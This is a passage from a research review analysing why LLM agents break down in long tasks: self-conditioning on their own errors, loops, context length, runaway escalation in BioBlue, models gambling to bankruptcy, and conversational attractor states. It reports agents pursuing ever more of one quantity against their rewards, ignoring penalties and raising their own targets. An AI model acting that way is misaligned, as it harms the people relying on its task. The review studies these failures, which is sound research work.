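The edited histories were equally long and the sum at turn 100 was equally easy, so neither policy bias nor lost track predicts self-conditioning. Exact copying doesn't predict it either, because the wrong totals are all different numbers. The model might be continuing a looser pattern, in which replies don't match the sums, or inferring that whoever wrote the replies is careless. Sinha and colleagues mention both possibilities. Labelling the wrong replies as someone else's work would help to tell these apart. Self-conditioning also differs from a loop, because a model that gets more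 sums wrong is still responding to the task.

### Similar failures in more realistic tasks

Sinha and colleagues also estimated how often agents fail in this way outside their own task. They used a public collection of failed runs from three benchmarks: ALFWorld, which simulates household chores in text; GAIA, which asks questions that require tools and web searches; and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Other researchers had noted what went wrong in the runs, and Sinha and colleagues looked for notes that described an agent repeating its earlier mistakes until the run failed. They estimated that this happened in about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA.

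These figures depend heavily on judgement. Sinha and colleagues point out that people can disagree about whether a step in such tasks was correct. They also searched under broad headings, such as inefficient plans and misjudged progress, which cover failures with many causes. In one of their WebShop examples, an agent endlessly rewords its query and pages through irrelevant results, which all four explanations predict. Nobody edited the histories of these runs, so the estimate covers failures that resemble self-conditioning, whatever caused them.

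### Step count or context length?

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Shubhra Mittal investigated whether agents fail because they have more steps to carry out or because they have more text to read. Three of the tasks involved keeping account balances, following a variable through a series of assignments, and applying edits to a short string. Nine models did each task in three versions with the same number of operations:

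- natural: one instruction per turn, with the full history in context
- compressed: one instruction per turn, with only the current state and the most recent turns in context
- padded: all the instructions in a single turn

The models did best in the natural version at every length. As tasks got longer, success fell faster in the compressed version. In the padded version, success started lower than in the natural one but fell at about the same rate. Mittal concludes that the harm comes from the number of steps, not the length of the context.

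The evidence supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. The compressed version removes information along with text, so it shows only that discarding history did not help. To test length directly, Mittal would have had to add irrelevant text while keeping the operations the same. The padded version is better evidence about the role of content, because the model has no earlier turns of its own to read and so can't be influenced by mistakes in them. Success still fell about as fast. Much of the decline in longer tasks therefore happens without any history of the agent's own actions, because there are more operations to get wrong.

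Mittal also reports that step accuracy falls between the first and last third of long runs, and takes this as evidence that the risk of an error rises. But Mittal doesn't define step accuracy, and describes errors as absorbing, meaning that agents rarely recover from them. In the string-editing task, one wrong edit makes every later string wrong, even if the agent makes every later edit correctly. If the measure compares each result with the true state, it will fall even when the risk of a new mistake is constant. For example, an agent that has a 2% risk of error per step and never recovers would average 90% accuracy in the first ten steps of a 30-step run and 60% in the last ten. The reported fall may therefore come largely from earlier errors, which the scoring in the running-sum task excludes.

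A fourth task gives clearer evidence of a rising risk. The agent has to follow a hidden chain for a set number of hops, using a tool at each node to find the next one. The table shows the success rates for five of the nine models. The last column shows the rate that a constant risk would predict for 16 hops, which is the square of the rate at 8.

| Model | 2 hops | 4 hops | 8 hops | 16 hops | 16 hops at constant risk |
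|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The three large open models did much worse at 16 hops than a constant risk of failure per hop would predict. GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell earlier, from 1.00 at 4 hops to 0.20 at 8. A mixture of easy and hard chains can't explain these drops, because it would make the success rate at 16 hops higher than the square of the rate at 8. The rates look like counts out of 15, so individual rates are imprecise, but a fall from 13 successes to 2 is hard to attribute to chance.

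Sixteen tool calls produce little text, so context length is an unlikely cause. The agents may have lost count of their hops. Mittal also found that replies in the wrong format became more common in longer tasks.

The paper's projections to well-known benchmarks are unreliable. From an average per-step reliability of 0.61, Mittal projects a success rate of 0.42 on eight-step tasks, but the paper's own formula gives 0.61⁸, or about 0.02.

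### A little extra text breaks a counter

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, added text while keeping the work the same. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning and with greedy decoding, processed 400 records, one per message. For each record, it had to write how many records it had received so far, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead of copying and adding. Codes reappeared after 5, 40, 150 or 300 steps. Serval scored each part of the reply separately in 20 episodes and repeated the experiment on a second machine.

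In the unedited episodes, the counter was right in all 8,000 replies. Errors in copying and adding were rare throughout, though the data don't rule out a modest rise. Only duplicate recognition clearly got worse. The hazard, meaning the chance of a first error at a given step if there had been none before, rose from about 0.2% before step 200 to 1.1% after it.

The late errors came from codes that the model had last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, of which it missed 28 out of 160, and from new codes that it wrongly reported as duplicates. It made that second mistake once in the first half of the episodes and 39 times in the second half. When a code came back after only 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, so being late in the episode was not enough to cause errors. An agent that misses repeats would redo old work, and one that reports false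 duplicates would skip work it had never done.

Self-conditioning doesn't seem to account for the whole rise. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind in the history, there were 3 duplicate errors in 2,682 steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 after it. This comparison includes only eight errors, and Serval chose it after seeing the data.

Serval then put a block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes before each new record. The harness removed each block from the history afterwards, so the context at step 100 was only about 14% longer than usual. The counter now failed in all 20 episodes, while copying and adding did not clearly suffer. Total length can't be the cause, because an unedited episode passes that length within a few dozen more steps, and the counter kept working there until step 400. The harm must come from the block's position or form.

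Text that a developer might well add to keep an agent on track did similar damage. A list of the codes already seen reduced the errors with duplicates, but it broke the counter in all 20 episodes. When Serval repeated the rules before every record, all eight episodes on the main machine for this test had an error with duplicates within 25 steps.

Another experiment changed the content of the history but not its length. Around step 100, Serval raised the counter in one of the model's own replies by 10. In all 20 episodes, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the correct count preceded every later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 episodes.

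This differs from what Sinha and colleagues observed. The model still added 1 correctly each time, so it made no new errors, and their scoring would have counted its later replies as correct. So a single false entry can spoil the rest of an episode without making the model less competent. Gemini's long search for the tea in Pokémon may have had a similar cause.

Reminders of the correct count also protected the counter against the irrelevant text. Over 200 steps, the counter failed in 15 of 20 episodes with the irrelevant block, in 19 when Serval added a meaningless line to the block, and in none when the added line gave the correct count. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 episodes that received one, only four then stayed correct until the end, for at least five steps.

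These results fit the explanation that the model loses track of its state, since it needed that state in a form it could easily use. But the reminders came from an experimenter who knew the right answer, and a real harness can supply them only if it tracks the state itself. Counting by one is also much simpler than most agents' tasks.

### Why shorter histories sometimes help

Removing old turns can help or hurt, depending on what the agent still needs from them. Sinha and colleagues gave Gemma3-12B a running-sum task and let it see only its most recent turns. The fewer turns it saw, the longer it stayed accurate. Removing turns works in this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. The result doesn't show whether length or content does the harm, because dropping old turns both shortens the history and removes errors from it.

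Meyerson and colleagues (2025) took this approach much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They divided a Towers of Hanoi puzzle into more than a million single moves and gave each model call only the information it needed for one move. The run finished without an error, but several calls voted on each move, so the result can't be attributed to the short context alone.

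In both cases, the researchers knew in advance what the next step would require. A coding agent's next step may depend on a test result from 200 steps earlier, and nobody knows which result until the agent needs it. This explains why compression did harm in Mittal's tasks and in *DeLoop*, even though a minimal context worked well for the puzzle.

### False feedback can break a loop

*Probing an Embodied LLM* reports an experiment in which Oussama Zenkri and Oliver Brock changed only whether the results in the history were true. Their puzzle box has four moving parts, each with two positions, and hidden interlocks determine which parts can move. The agent has 20 moves to free one particular part, so a long context plays no role.

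The idea came from a surprising result with a real robot. OpenAI's o1 opened the box in 80% of trials, whether it saw camera images or an exact description of the parts. But it needed 11 moves to reach that success rate with plain images and 15 with the description, even though it misread about 22% of the changes in the images and only 5% of those in the description. There were only ten trials of each kind.

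To test whether misreading itself could help, Zenkri and Brock simulated the box with GPT-4o as the agent. With a set probability, they told the agent the opposite of what its action had done. They ran 30 trials at each noise level. The agent succeeded in 23% of trials when all reports were true and in about 66%, or 2.85 times as many, when 40% were false. Success fell again with more noise.

A loop here means a sequence of at least three actions that occurred twice in the same trial. About 80% of trials contained a loop when all the reports were true. When 40% of the reports were false, this share was roughly a quarter lower.

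The lost-track explanation predicts the opposite, because an agent with false records should have more trouble knowing what it has done. Policy bias fits better. When a move is blocked, a false report shows the agent a different state, which can lead it to choose differently. Copying could also explain the finding, if a series of identical results strengthens the pattern in the history.

The agent was probably not reasoning any better. False reports made its actions more varied, which may be enough to open a box with only four parts. The connection between loops and failure is also weaker than it looks. Successful trials end early and leave fewer moves in which to loop, so loops and failure would be correlated even if loops did no harm. At the 40% level, more trials succeeded than were free of loops, so at least a fifth of the trials succeeded despite containing a loop.

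### When a record invites repetition and when it prevents it

Two experiments with recorded actions appear to contradict each other. In Gumaan's main experiment, adding a failed call to the history made the model more likely to write it again. In *DeLoop*, the agent was far more likely to repeat a call when the call was missing from the history. Gumaan's free runs, in which the agent chose its own actions, help explain the difference.

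| Experiment | Model size | Who chose the call | What the call returned | Repeats without the record | Repeats with the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumaan, main experiment | 0.1 to 1.7 billion | the experimenter | an error | 6% | 54% |
| Gumaan, free runs | 0.5 billion | the agent | an error | 80% | 31% |
| *DeLoop* | 8 billion | the agent | any result | 48.8% | 3.3% |

Only the direction of the effect is comparable across the rows, because each experiment measured repetition differently.

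In the free runs, the record reduced repetition, as it did in *DeLoop*, even though the model was tiny and the calls had failed, as in Gumaan's main experiment. A small model and a failed call are therefore not enough to make a record harmful. The important difference is how likely the call was beforehand. Gumaan supplied a very unlikely call in the main experiment, while the agents in the free runs and *DeLoop* chose their own calls, which were likely.

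One possible explanation for the conflicting results is that a record moves the probability of a repeat towards some level q, raising probabilities that start below q and lowering those that start above it. On these figures, q would be between 30% and 55% for the tiny models and around 3% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The starting probability would then explain why the record has opposite effects, but not why q is so much lower in *DeLoop*.

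Model size is one possible explanation, since the larger models in Gumaan's SmolLM2 family copied less. Another is the result of the call, since an agent that has found a phone number has no reason to look it up again, but an agent whose lookup failed still needs the number. The *DeLoop* experiments show that results matter, because telling the agent what a call would return made it much less likely to make that call. But no experiment has varied size and result separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

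The larger model may still be copying its earlier calls. Chen and colleagues also counted near-repeats, in which the agent uses the same tool with different arguments and either the result is the same or the arguments differ only slightly. These made up 46.7% of actions with the full history and 34.3% with compression, although compression made exact repeats much more common. If agents copy the form of their earlier calls, near-repeats should become rarer once a summary replaces the text of those calls. But the effect is small: among actions that were not exact repeats, the share of near-repeats fell only from 50% to 46%. Many near-repeats were probably also useful, since with the full history they were more common in tasks that the agent solved.

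### An experiment that would decide

An experimenter could settle this by giving models of different sizes from one family the same decision points. At each point, the experimenter would pick one call the model is likely to write and one it is unlikely to write, and prepare a successful and a failed result for each call. The models would then see four versions of the history: one without the call, one with the call and its result, one with the call and a neutral note, and one that describes the result without quoting the call.

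- If the starting probability decides, the record will make unlikely calls more likely and likely calls less likely, in models of every size.
- If copying fades with size, the largest models will not become more likely to repeat a call that failed, even if they would hardly ever have written it themselves.
- If the result decides, records of successful calls will prevent repetition and records of failed calls will encourage it, however likely the calls were at the start.

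Gumaan names a model with 8 billion parameters as the first one to try.

The same design could also test what happens late in an episode by inserting 10, 100 or 300 further steps between the record and the decision, once with varied and correct steps and once with steps full of errors and repeats. If the agent repeats the call more often as the number of correct steps grows, length does harm by weakening the influence of the record. If the agent repeats the call more often only after the faulty steps, the harm comes from the content of the history.

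## Why do some runs escalate instead of repeating?

In BioBlue, GPT-4o mini's runaway run went from 15 units of food to 325. Exact copying can't produce that increase, but copying the rule "add 5" could. The alternative explanation is that language models tend to maximise, and that this tendency takes over when they start to lose track of the task. Pihlakas and Kuriakose's published reward formulas help to decide between these explanations because they show what a maximiser would have done.

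### What the escalation cost

In the two-level task, the agent earns 1 point for each unit it eats. If a level is more than 10 above its target, the agent loses 10 points for every unit of the excess, and it loses them again at each step until the level comes down. At step 99 of the runaway run, the agent ate 325 units for level B, which then stood 10,984 above its target:

- reward for eating: 325
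- penalty for the excess: 10 × 10,984 = 109,840

The damage began much earlier, at step 31, when the agent ate 15 units. They earned 15 points once but added 150 points to the penalty at each of the 70 steps from then to the end, or 10,500 points in all. Random changes lower each level by about 1 per step on average, so the agent could have eaten roughly 100 units for B over the whole episode without a penalty, but it ate about 11,000.

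In the balancing task, the reward for harvesting a good is log₁.₀₁(new total) − log₁.₀₁(old total), which equals ln(new total / old total) / ln 1.01. At the last step of Claude 3.5 Haiku's 10, 0 run, the agent had 1,066 units of A and 154 of B. Its two extreme options were

- ten more units of A: ln(1,076/1,066) / ln 1.01 ≈ 0.9
- ten more units of B: ln(164/154) / ln 1.01 ≈ 6.3

It chose A. There is also a penalty for imbalance, equal to the average distance of the two totals from their mean, minus 1. At that step the totals were 1,076 and 154, each 461 away from their mean of 615, so the penalty was 460.

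Over the 100 steps, this agent earned about 254 points from harvesting and lost about 21,400 to imbalance. An even split would have earned about 337 with almost no penalty.

### Two hypotheses about reward

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that models may fall back on a learned assumption that more reward is always better. This assumption is usual in reinforcement learning, and a model has to learn the exceptions, such as food, which a body can have too much of. An uncertain agent would then try to increase a quantity that it should keep near a target. The prompts may encourage this, since they all end with the instruction to "optimise for the best rewards". But the prompt for the single-level task contains the same words, and both models coped with that task.

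Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that training may have taught models to add objectives together linearly. Suppose an agent can harvest ten units in total, and values each unit of A at 1.01 and each unit of B at 1. Ten units of A are worth 10.1, five of each are worth 10.05, and ten of B are worth 10. The best choice is all A, however small the difference between the two values. Economists call this a corner solution. With diminishing returns, each further unit of A is worth less than the last, so the best choice is a mixture. Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out that an early Anthropic method for training assistants weighted helpfulness and harmlessness linearly. They propose training with rewards that level off or fall as the agent gets more of one thing, which would make balance the best strategy.

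The reward calculations count against both hypotheses. BioBlue's rewards already flatten out or decline, so an agent that added them up would still do best by balancing. It would choose 10, 0 only if it added up the harvested goods instead of the rewards. Even an agent that ignored the imbalance penalty and considered only its harvest reward should have switched to B, because the reward for ten units of A fell from about 5.6 at step 11 to 0.9 at step 100.

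Linear addition also doesn't explain the two-level runaway well. Food is unlimited there, so eating for B takes nothing away from A. An agent that added up everything it ate would have overeaten for both levels, but this one kept A within a few units of its target. The agent may still have a cruder preference for more of one thing, which doesn't track the rewards it receives.

### Steps or a jump

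The two-level task sets no upper limit on eating. An agent maximizing how much it ate could have written a million at the first step. GPT-4o mini instead wrote 15, 20, 25 and so on, and took almost 70 steps to reach 325.

The balancing task has a limit of 10 units per step, and a maximiser should go straight to it. The two agents that ended up harvesting a single good instead got there one unit at a time. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, harvested 6 units of one good and 4 of the other, then 7 and 3, then 8 and 2. These harvests look like number series that the agents are continuing.

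A series could also explain why some runs escalate and others repeat. The next term after 9, 1 and 10, 0 would be 11, −1, which the rules forbid, so the agent can only stay where it is. In the two-level task nothing blocks the next term, and the series keeps growing. On this reading, the same process ends in repetition where there is a ceiling and in escalation where there is none. (The harness discards forbidden answers and asks again, so the printed record would not show an attempt at 11, −1, though Pihlakas and Kuriakose report that forbidden answers were rare at most.)

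Series can fall as well as rise. In another two-level run, GPT-4o mini ate irregular amounts for B until the level was more than 200 above its target. From step 91 it ate 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 units, when the right amount was 0 throughout. A maximiser has no reason to eat less each time, but an agent that continues a series may go down as easily as up. The agent may instead have been slowly correcting its overeating, but it then stayed at 3. Falling series are probably harder to notice because they end at or near zero, where the agent does little harm. If so, a collection of clear failures will contain more rising series than falling ones even if models have no preference for larger amounts.

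Two other explanations of the runaway don't fit the data. One is that the agent mistook its excess for a shortfall, but then it would have eaten about 300 units at step 31, when B was about 300 above target, and it ate only 15. The other is that it ate a fixed share of the level, but that share rose from about 5% at step 31 to 8% at step 45 and fell to 3% by step 99.

Continuing a series still doesn't explain how the overeating began. Level B rose from 33 to 284 above target between steps 12 and 26, before the regular increments started. To cause this, the agent must have eaten nearly 20 units per step on average, when it should have eaten none. Something else made it overeat at this stage, and a preference for more is a reasonable candidate.

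Equal increments are also consistent with a cautious maximiser. Such an agent might raise its consumption a little, see the reward for eating go up, and raise it again. It would move in steady steps if it responded only to that reward and ignored the penalty beside it. The comparison is therefore an inference from a handful of printed runs that Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose for their clarity. Changing the history would test that inference.

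| Change | If the agent continues a number series | If the agent wants more |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the order of its past actions | the even increments stop | it keeps overeating |
| Show only the current state | it eats nothing while the level is too high | it keeps overeating |
| Hide the rewards but keep the levels and actions | the increments continue | overeating weakens |
| Insert a falling series, such as 25, 20, 15 | it goes on falling | it turns upwards |

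Pihlakas has proposed several experiments of this kind, including dropping single steps from the history, inserting runaway steps, and replacing the word "reward" with "penalty". He also points out that an agent shown only the current state might still continue a runaway, because a level far above its target is itself a sign that one is under way. That result would be evidence against copying, but it would fit an agent that infers a reckless character from the situation. Hiding the rewards has a similar weakness, since an agent that seeks more reward could still guess that eating is rewarded.

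### Agents at the slot machine

Gambling offers a different test of whether models maximise, because the best choice is to stop. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models $100 each and a slot machine that pays three times the bet with 30% probability. The expected return is 0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.10, a loss of 10 cents per dollar bet. Each round, the model could bet or stop and keep its remaining money.

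In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model could bet any amount from $5 to its whole balance. Lee and colleagues tested both conditions with 32 versions of the prompt, which could include the odds, a hint about hidden patterns, an instruction to maximise reward, or an instruction to set a target. Each percentage below comes from 1,600 games.

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, chosen bets | Average chosen bet |
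|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | $23.50 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | $10.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $44.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | $17.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $20.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | $23.80 |

Larger bets alone could explain this gap. A player who bets $10 at a time needs at least ten losses to go bankrupt, and every model averaged fewer than ten rounds when bets were fixed.

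Lee and colleagues therefore ran Llama under four rules that differ by one freedom at a time.

| Who sets the bet | Bankrupt | Average bet | Bets again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The experimenters, at $70 | 2% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 |
| The model, once, up to $70 | 5% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 |
| The model, every round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 |
| The model, every round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 |

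Llama went bankrupt most often under the rules that led to the smallest bets. It lost its money because it kept playing after losses, which it did when it could change its bet each time. Gemini behaved similarly in games with a $70 limit and all five additions to the prompt. When bets were fixed, it staked $64.50 per round and went bankrupt in 20% of games. When it could choose its bets, it staked $47.90 per round and went bankrupt in 62%.

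Most of the harm thus came from persistence, which makes gambling an imperfect parallel to a runaway. But there was some escalation too. Llama tended to bet a larger share of its balance as a game went on, and this trend was much clearer when it chose the size of its bets (the average rank correlation between share and round number was 0.44, against 0.11 with fixed bets). Part of the rise occurred because the same bet is a larger share of a shrinking balance. The four commercial models also raised their bets more often after wins than after losses, and more often the longer a winning streak lasted. An agent that only continued its earlier pattern of bets would not respond to results in this way.

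### Do the gamblers want more, or are they copying?

Two findings suggest that these models were not working out how to earn the most. Bankruptcy was no rarer overall when prompts stated both the payout and the odds, though it was 5 to 8 percentage points rarer when Lee and colleagues compared prompts with the same number of additions. They also told the models outright that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best. In games where the models chose their bets, this reduced bankruptcy from 32% to 2% in Gemini and from 15% to 0% in Gemma, but Llama still went bankrupt in 47% of games, down from 82%.

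Telling models to set a target increased bankruptcies more than telling them to maximise reward. In a second game, the model could choose among three gambles with the same expected loss but different risks, or take its money and leave. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash went bankrupt in 34% of games with the plain prompt, 39% when the prompt told them to maximise reward, and 53% when it told them to set their own target. The instruction to maximise may have had a smaller effect because models don't act on it, or because they were already trying to maximise without it.

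By a strict count, the commercial models raised their target during play in 37% of the games in which the prompt asked them only to set one. In one game, GPT-4o mini doubled its money to $200 and then aimed for at least $500. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku was down to $66 and wrote that it wanted to reach $100 and needed to gain $34 or more. An agent that raises its goal whenever it reaches it will escalate even if it doesn't assume that more is always better, and an agent still short of its goal has a reason not to stop.

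A direct test gave little support to the idea that agents escalate by copying a pattern in their context. Lee and colleagues added a worked example of a game to the slot machine prompt, with either cautious or growing bets. When models could choose their bet size, the example with growing bets raised Gemini's bankruptcy rate from 21% to 52%, though it also contained an error that made large bets look more profitable. Llama went bankrupt in about 82% of games with either example, Gemma almost never did, and the two GPT models showed no clear difference. The experiment shows that one escalating example is seldom enough to cause escalation, but it doesn't test the effect of an agent's own history, which grows by a line with every bet. The runaway agent in BioBlue had dozens of its own earlier steps in its context.

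### Signs of risk inside the models

If escalation came from a general drive for more, the same internal signal might appear in every task. Lee and colleagues looked for such a signal in Llama and Gemma with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. In the 2025 version of their paper, they replaced the activity of 361 of Llama's features with values typical of games in which it had stopped in time. This raised its rate of stopping by nearly 30%.

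The current version distinguishes more clearly between predicting risk and changing it. In Gemma, the record of the slot machine game explained 14% of the variation in how risky the next decision would be. Adding the model's internal features raised this to 20%, so the features contain information that the record lacks. But pushing the model along the direction that best predicted risk did not change its bets, which shows that a signal that predicts a risky bet does not necessarily cause it. To change the bets, Lee and colleagues had to build a different direction, using the behaviour itself.

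The evidence for a drive shared across games is mixed. For each game, Lee and colleagues found the direction in the model's activity that best separated runs ending in bankruptcy from runs where the model stopped in time. The directions for different games were almost perpendicular, which suggests that each game has its own signal. Yet in Gemma, a direction learned from one game could still separate the outcomes of another, often quite well. In Llama's later layers, the direction from the game with three gambles did no better than chance on the slot machine.

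### Two copies in conversation

Runs can also escalate when there is no reward or number to increase. Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models describes conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 that were told little more than that they were free to do what they liked. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then expressed lavish gratitude, and by 30 turns most of the conversations had progressed to cosmic unity, Sanskrit words, emojis or empty messages. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations move towards from different starting points.

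Across 200 such conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one and 96 times on average. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. The model also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests that gave it a task or role, sometimes a harmful one. Anthropic had not trained for this state and reports no other like it.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarises one proposed explanation, in which each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tone. A small bias is then enough to cause escalation. If every reply were 10% more effusive than the one before, the tone would be 1.1³⁰ ≈ 17 times as strong after 30 turns, whereas a 10% decrease per reply would leave it at 4% of its initial strength. Like the runaway's extra 5 units, the increase in any single reply is too small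 to look strange.

This explains why the tone grows but not why it grows in that direction. Ko and Geiping provide evidence that the direction depends on the model. They had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns, and converted each reply into a 384-number vector representing its content and style. Replies from different models started close together and then separated by model. For all eight models compared, a model's final replies were closer to each other than to those of the nearest other model. The result was similar when the roles were neutral instead of opposing, and when they repeated some debates with new random draws. When different models debated each other, their replies moved closer together, but some models moved more than others. Claude 4.5 Haiku drew its partners towards its own style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation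 itself, while GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily towards its partners' styles.

A policy bias that feedback amplifies would produce this result. However, a run can settle into a recognisable style without going to an extreme, and most of the end states that Ko and Geiping found may be quite ordinary.

The spiritual theme is not unique to Claude. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, had six models each talk to a copy of themselves for 60 messages. Several converged on the spiritual state that Anthropic had described. The researchers then gave the models harmful requests with the finished conversation still in context. The models answered safely more often than they did without a prior conversation, and most often after conversations that had reached the spiritual state. An extreme tone therefore doesn't necessarily make a model more willing to do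 harm, though the models in this experiment had no long task to continue.

Reaching the extreme also depends on the conversation having to continue. When Anthropic let the copies of Claude Opus 4 end their conversation at any time, the copies stopped after about seven turns. They had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but the spiritual phase had not begun. BioBlue's agents could not stop early, because every episode ran for 100 steps and each step required another number.

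## Do larger models, reasoning and reinforcement learning remove the problem?

Most of the experiments so far used small or outdated models. The strongest models of late 2026 break down far less often, and the best run a simulated business for a year without an obvious collapse. However, several models tested in July 2026 still ended up using only a few actions or gave up.

Which improvements should have helped depends on which of the four explanations is right. If agents copy patterns in their context, a larger model could do better or worse, because it follows patterns more closely but also makes better use of error messages. If agents misread their own actions as evidence, a model that imitates better has the same fault, and only training on its own episodes should remove it. If the policy prefers easy steps to hard ones, a stronger model should loop on harder tasks, because fewer steps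 are hard for it. If agents lose track, larger context windows and better notes should delay the problem, and the harness should matter as much as the model.

### Loops and model size

*TIDE*, published in February 2026, measured loops in 17 models across five environments. Three are puzzles the agent can work out without feedback: stacking blocks, crossing a frozen lake with holes in the ice, and Sudoku. The other two, ALFWorld's household chores and WebShop's online shop, require the agent to gather information by acting.

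The loop ratio is the share of an agent's actions spent in loops. An agent completes a cycle when the environment returns to an earlier state or an action leaves it unchanged, and a loop is a cycle that repeats the one immediately before it. An agent that steps left, right, left, right has a loop ratio of 50%, because the first left and right count as exploration. The ratio doesn't count escalation, because the environment never returns to an earlier state, and it doesn't count an action that the agent repeats after doing something else.

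The table gives the loop ratio in percent for 13 of the models.

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | Blocks | Frozen lake | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.3 | 36.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.5 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 37.7 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 14.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.8 | 1.5 | 7.6 | 16.7 | 9.5 |
| GLM-4 32B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
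| Phi-4 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 12.3 | 24.3 | 21.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 4.4 | 4.5 | 28.5 | 9.8 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| Phi-4, reasoning | 1.4 | 35.7 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning | 9.5 | 9.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Larger models in a family usually loop less, though not as consistently as *TIDE* concludes. Among the Qwen, Llama and GLM models that do not reason before acting, the larger model looped less in 12 of 15 comparisons. Two of the three exceptions come from the frozen lake, where the larger Llama model looped more but solved 44% of the tasks, against 12% for the smaller one. A weak agent may fall through the ice early and so have less time to loop.

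The largest models, from DeepSeek and Google, hardly looped by this measure, but the measure is lenient. *DeLoop* counts a run as looping after a single wasted repeat, and by that rule the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in about a third of its runs, even with its full history. Avoiding loops doesn't guarantee success either. GLM-4 32B never looped in ALFWorld but still failed 62% of its tasks.

*TIDE* compared agents that could read their history with agents that saw only the task and the current state. On the frozen lake, where the current state contains everything an agent needs, several models did worse with the history, and the weaker open models had the largest drops. On the puzzles, the history made almost no difference to the strongest models. The copying explanation predicts this pattern if copying has less influence on better models, but irrelevant text could also distract a weak model.

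Loops were also associated with poor results in logs from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer through its screen. For most agents, about half of the looping actions were clicks. *TIDE* attributes this to agents failing to locate the right spot on the screen. Such an agent may choose what to click but keep missing it, so improving its ability to locate things on the screen would help more than improving its memory.

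### What reasoning changes

Three of the models in the table appear both with and without reasoning, which gives another 15 comparisons. The reasoning version looped less in eight of them and more in seven. All three models looped less with reasoning on the frozen lake and more in ALFWorld. One possible reason is that thinking can solve a puzzle whose state is fully visible, but can't reveal which cupboard holds an object. In WebShop, one Qwen model's loops nearly disappeared with reasoning, while Phi-4's loop ratio rose from 2.6% to 35.7%. The reasoning versions were also trained differently, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of writing out a chain of thought.

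In the running-sum task of Sinha and colleagues, reasoning removed the effect of earlier mistakes, but Pipis and colleagues found that reasoning models often loop within a single chain of thought. These results are compatible because the harness in the running-sum task deleted old reasoning after each turn, while nothing clears a chain of thought as the model writes it. After 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the model is still reading all of that output, with no tool results in between.

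The tasks also differ in difficulty. Each addition is easy for a reasoning model, while most of the models that Pipis and colleagues tested looped more on harder contest problems. An agent that reasons can therefore be unaffected by a wrong answer from ten steps ago and still get stuck in a loop while reasoning about the current step.

The protection may also depend on whether the harness deletes old reasoning. Codex keeps in the prompt the reasoning that led to a tool call, so its agent still reads its old thoughts as well as its old actions. Repeating the running-sum task with the old reasoning left in the context would show whether deleting it protected the models.

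More reasoning does not reliably improve long episodes. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a June 2026 post on Anthropic's models in a simulated vending business, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much better when the testers lowered its reasoning effort from the maximum to the next level tested. Claude Fable 5 earned about the same at every level.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning should reduce self-delusion and compounding errors, because the model trains on episodes that contain its own mistakes. An attempt that ends in a loop also receives less reward than one that escapes the loop, so training might teach the model to stop copying failed calls.

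The size of the lesson depends on how much the attempts differ. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model tries the same task several times, and each attempt i gets the score

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / standard deviation of R,

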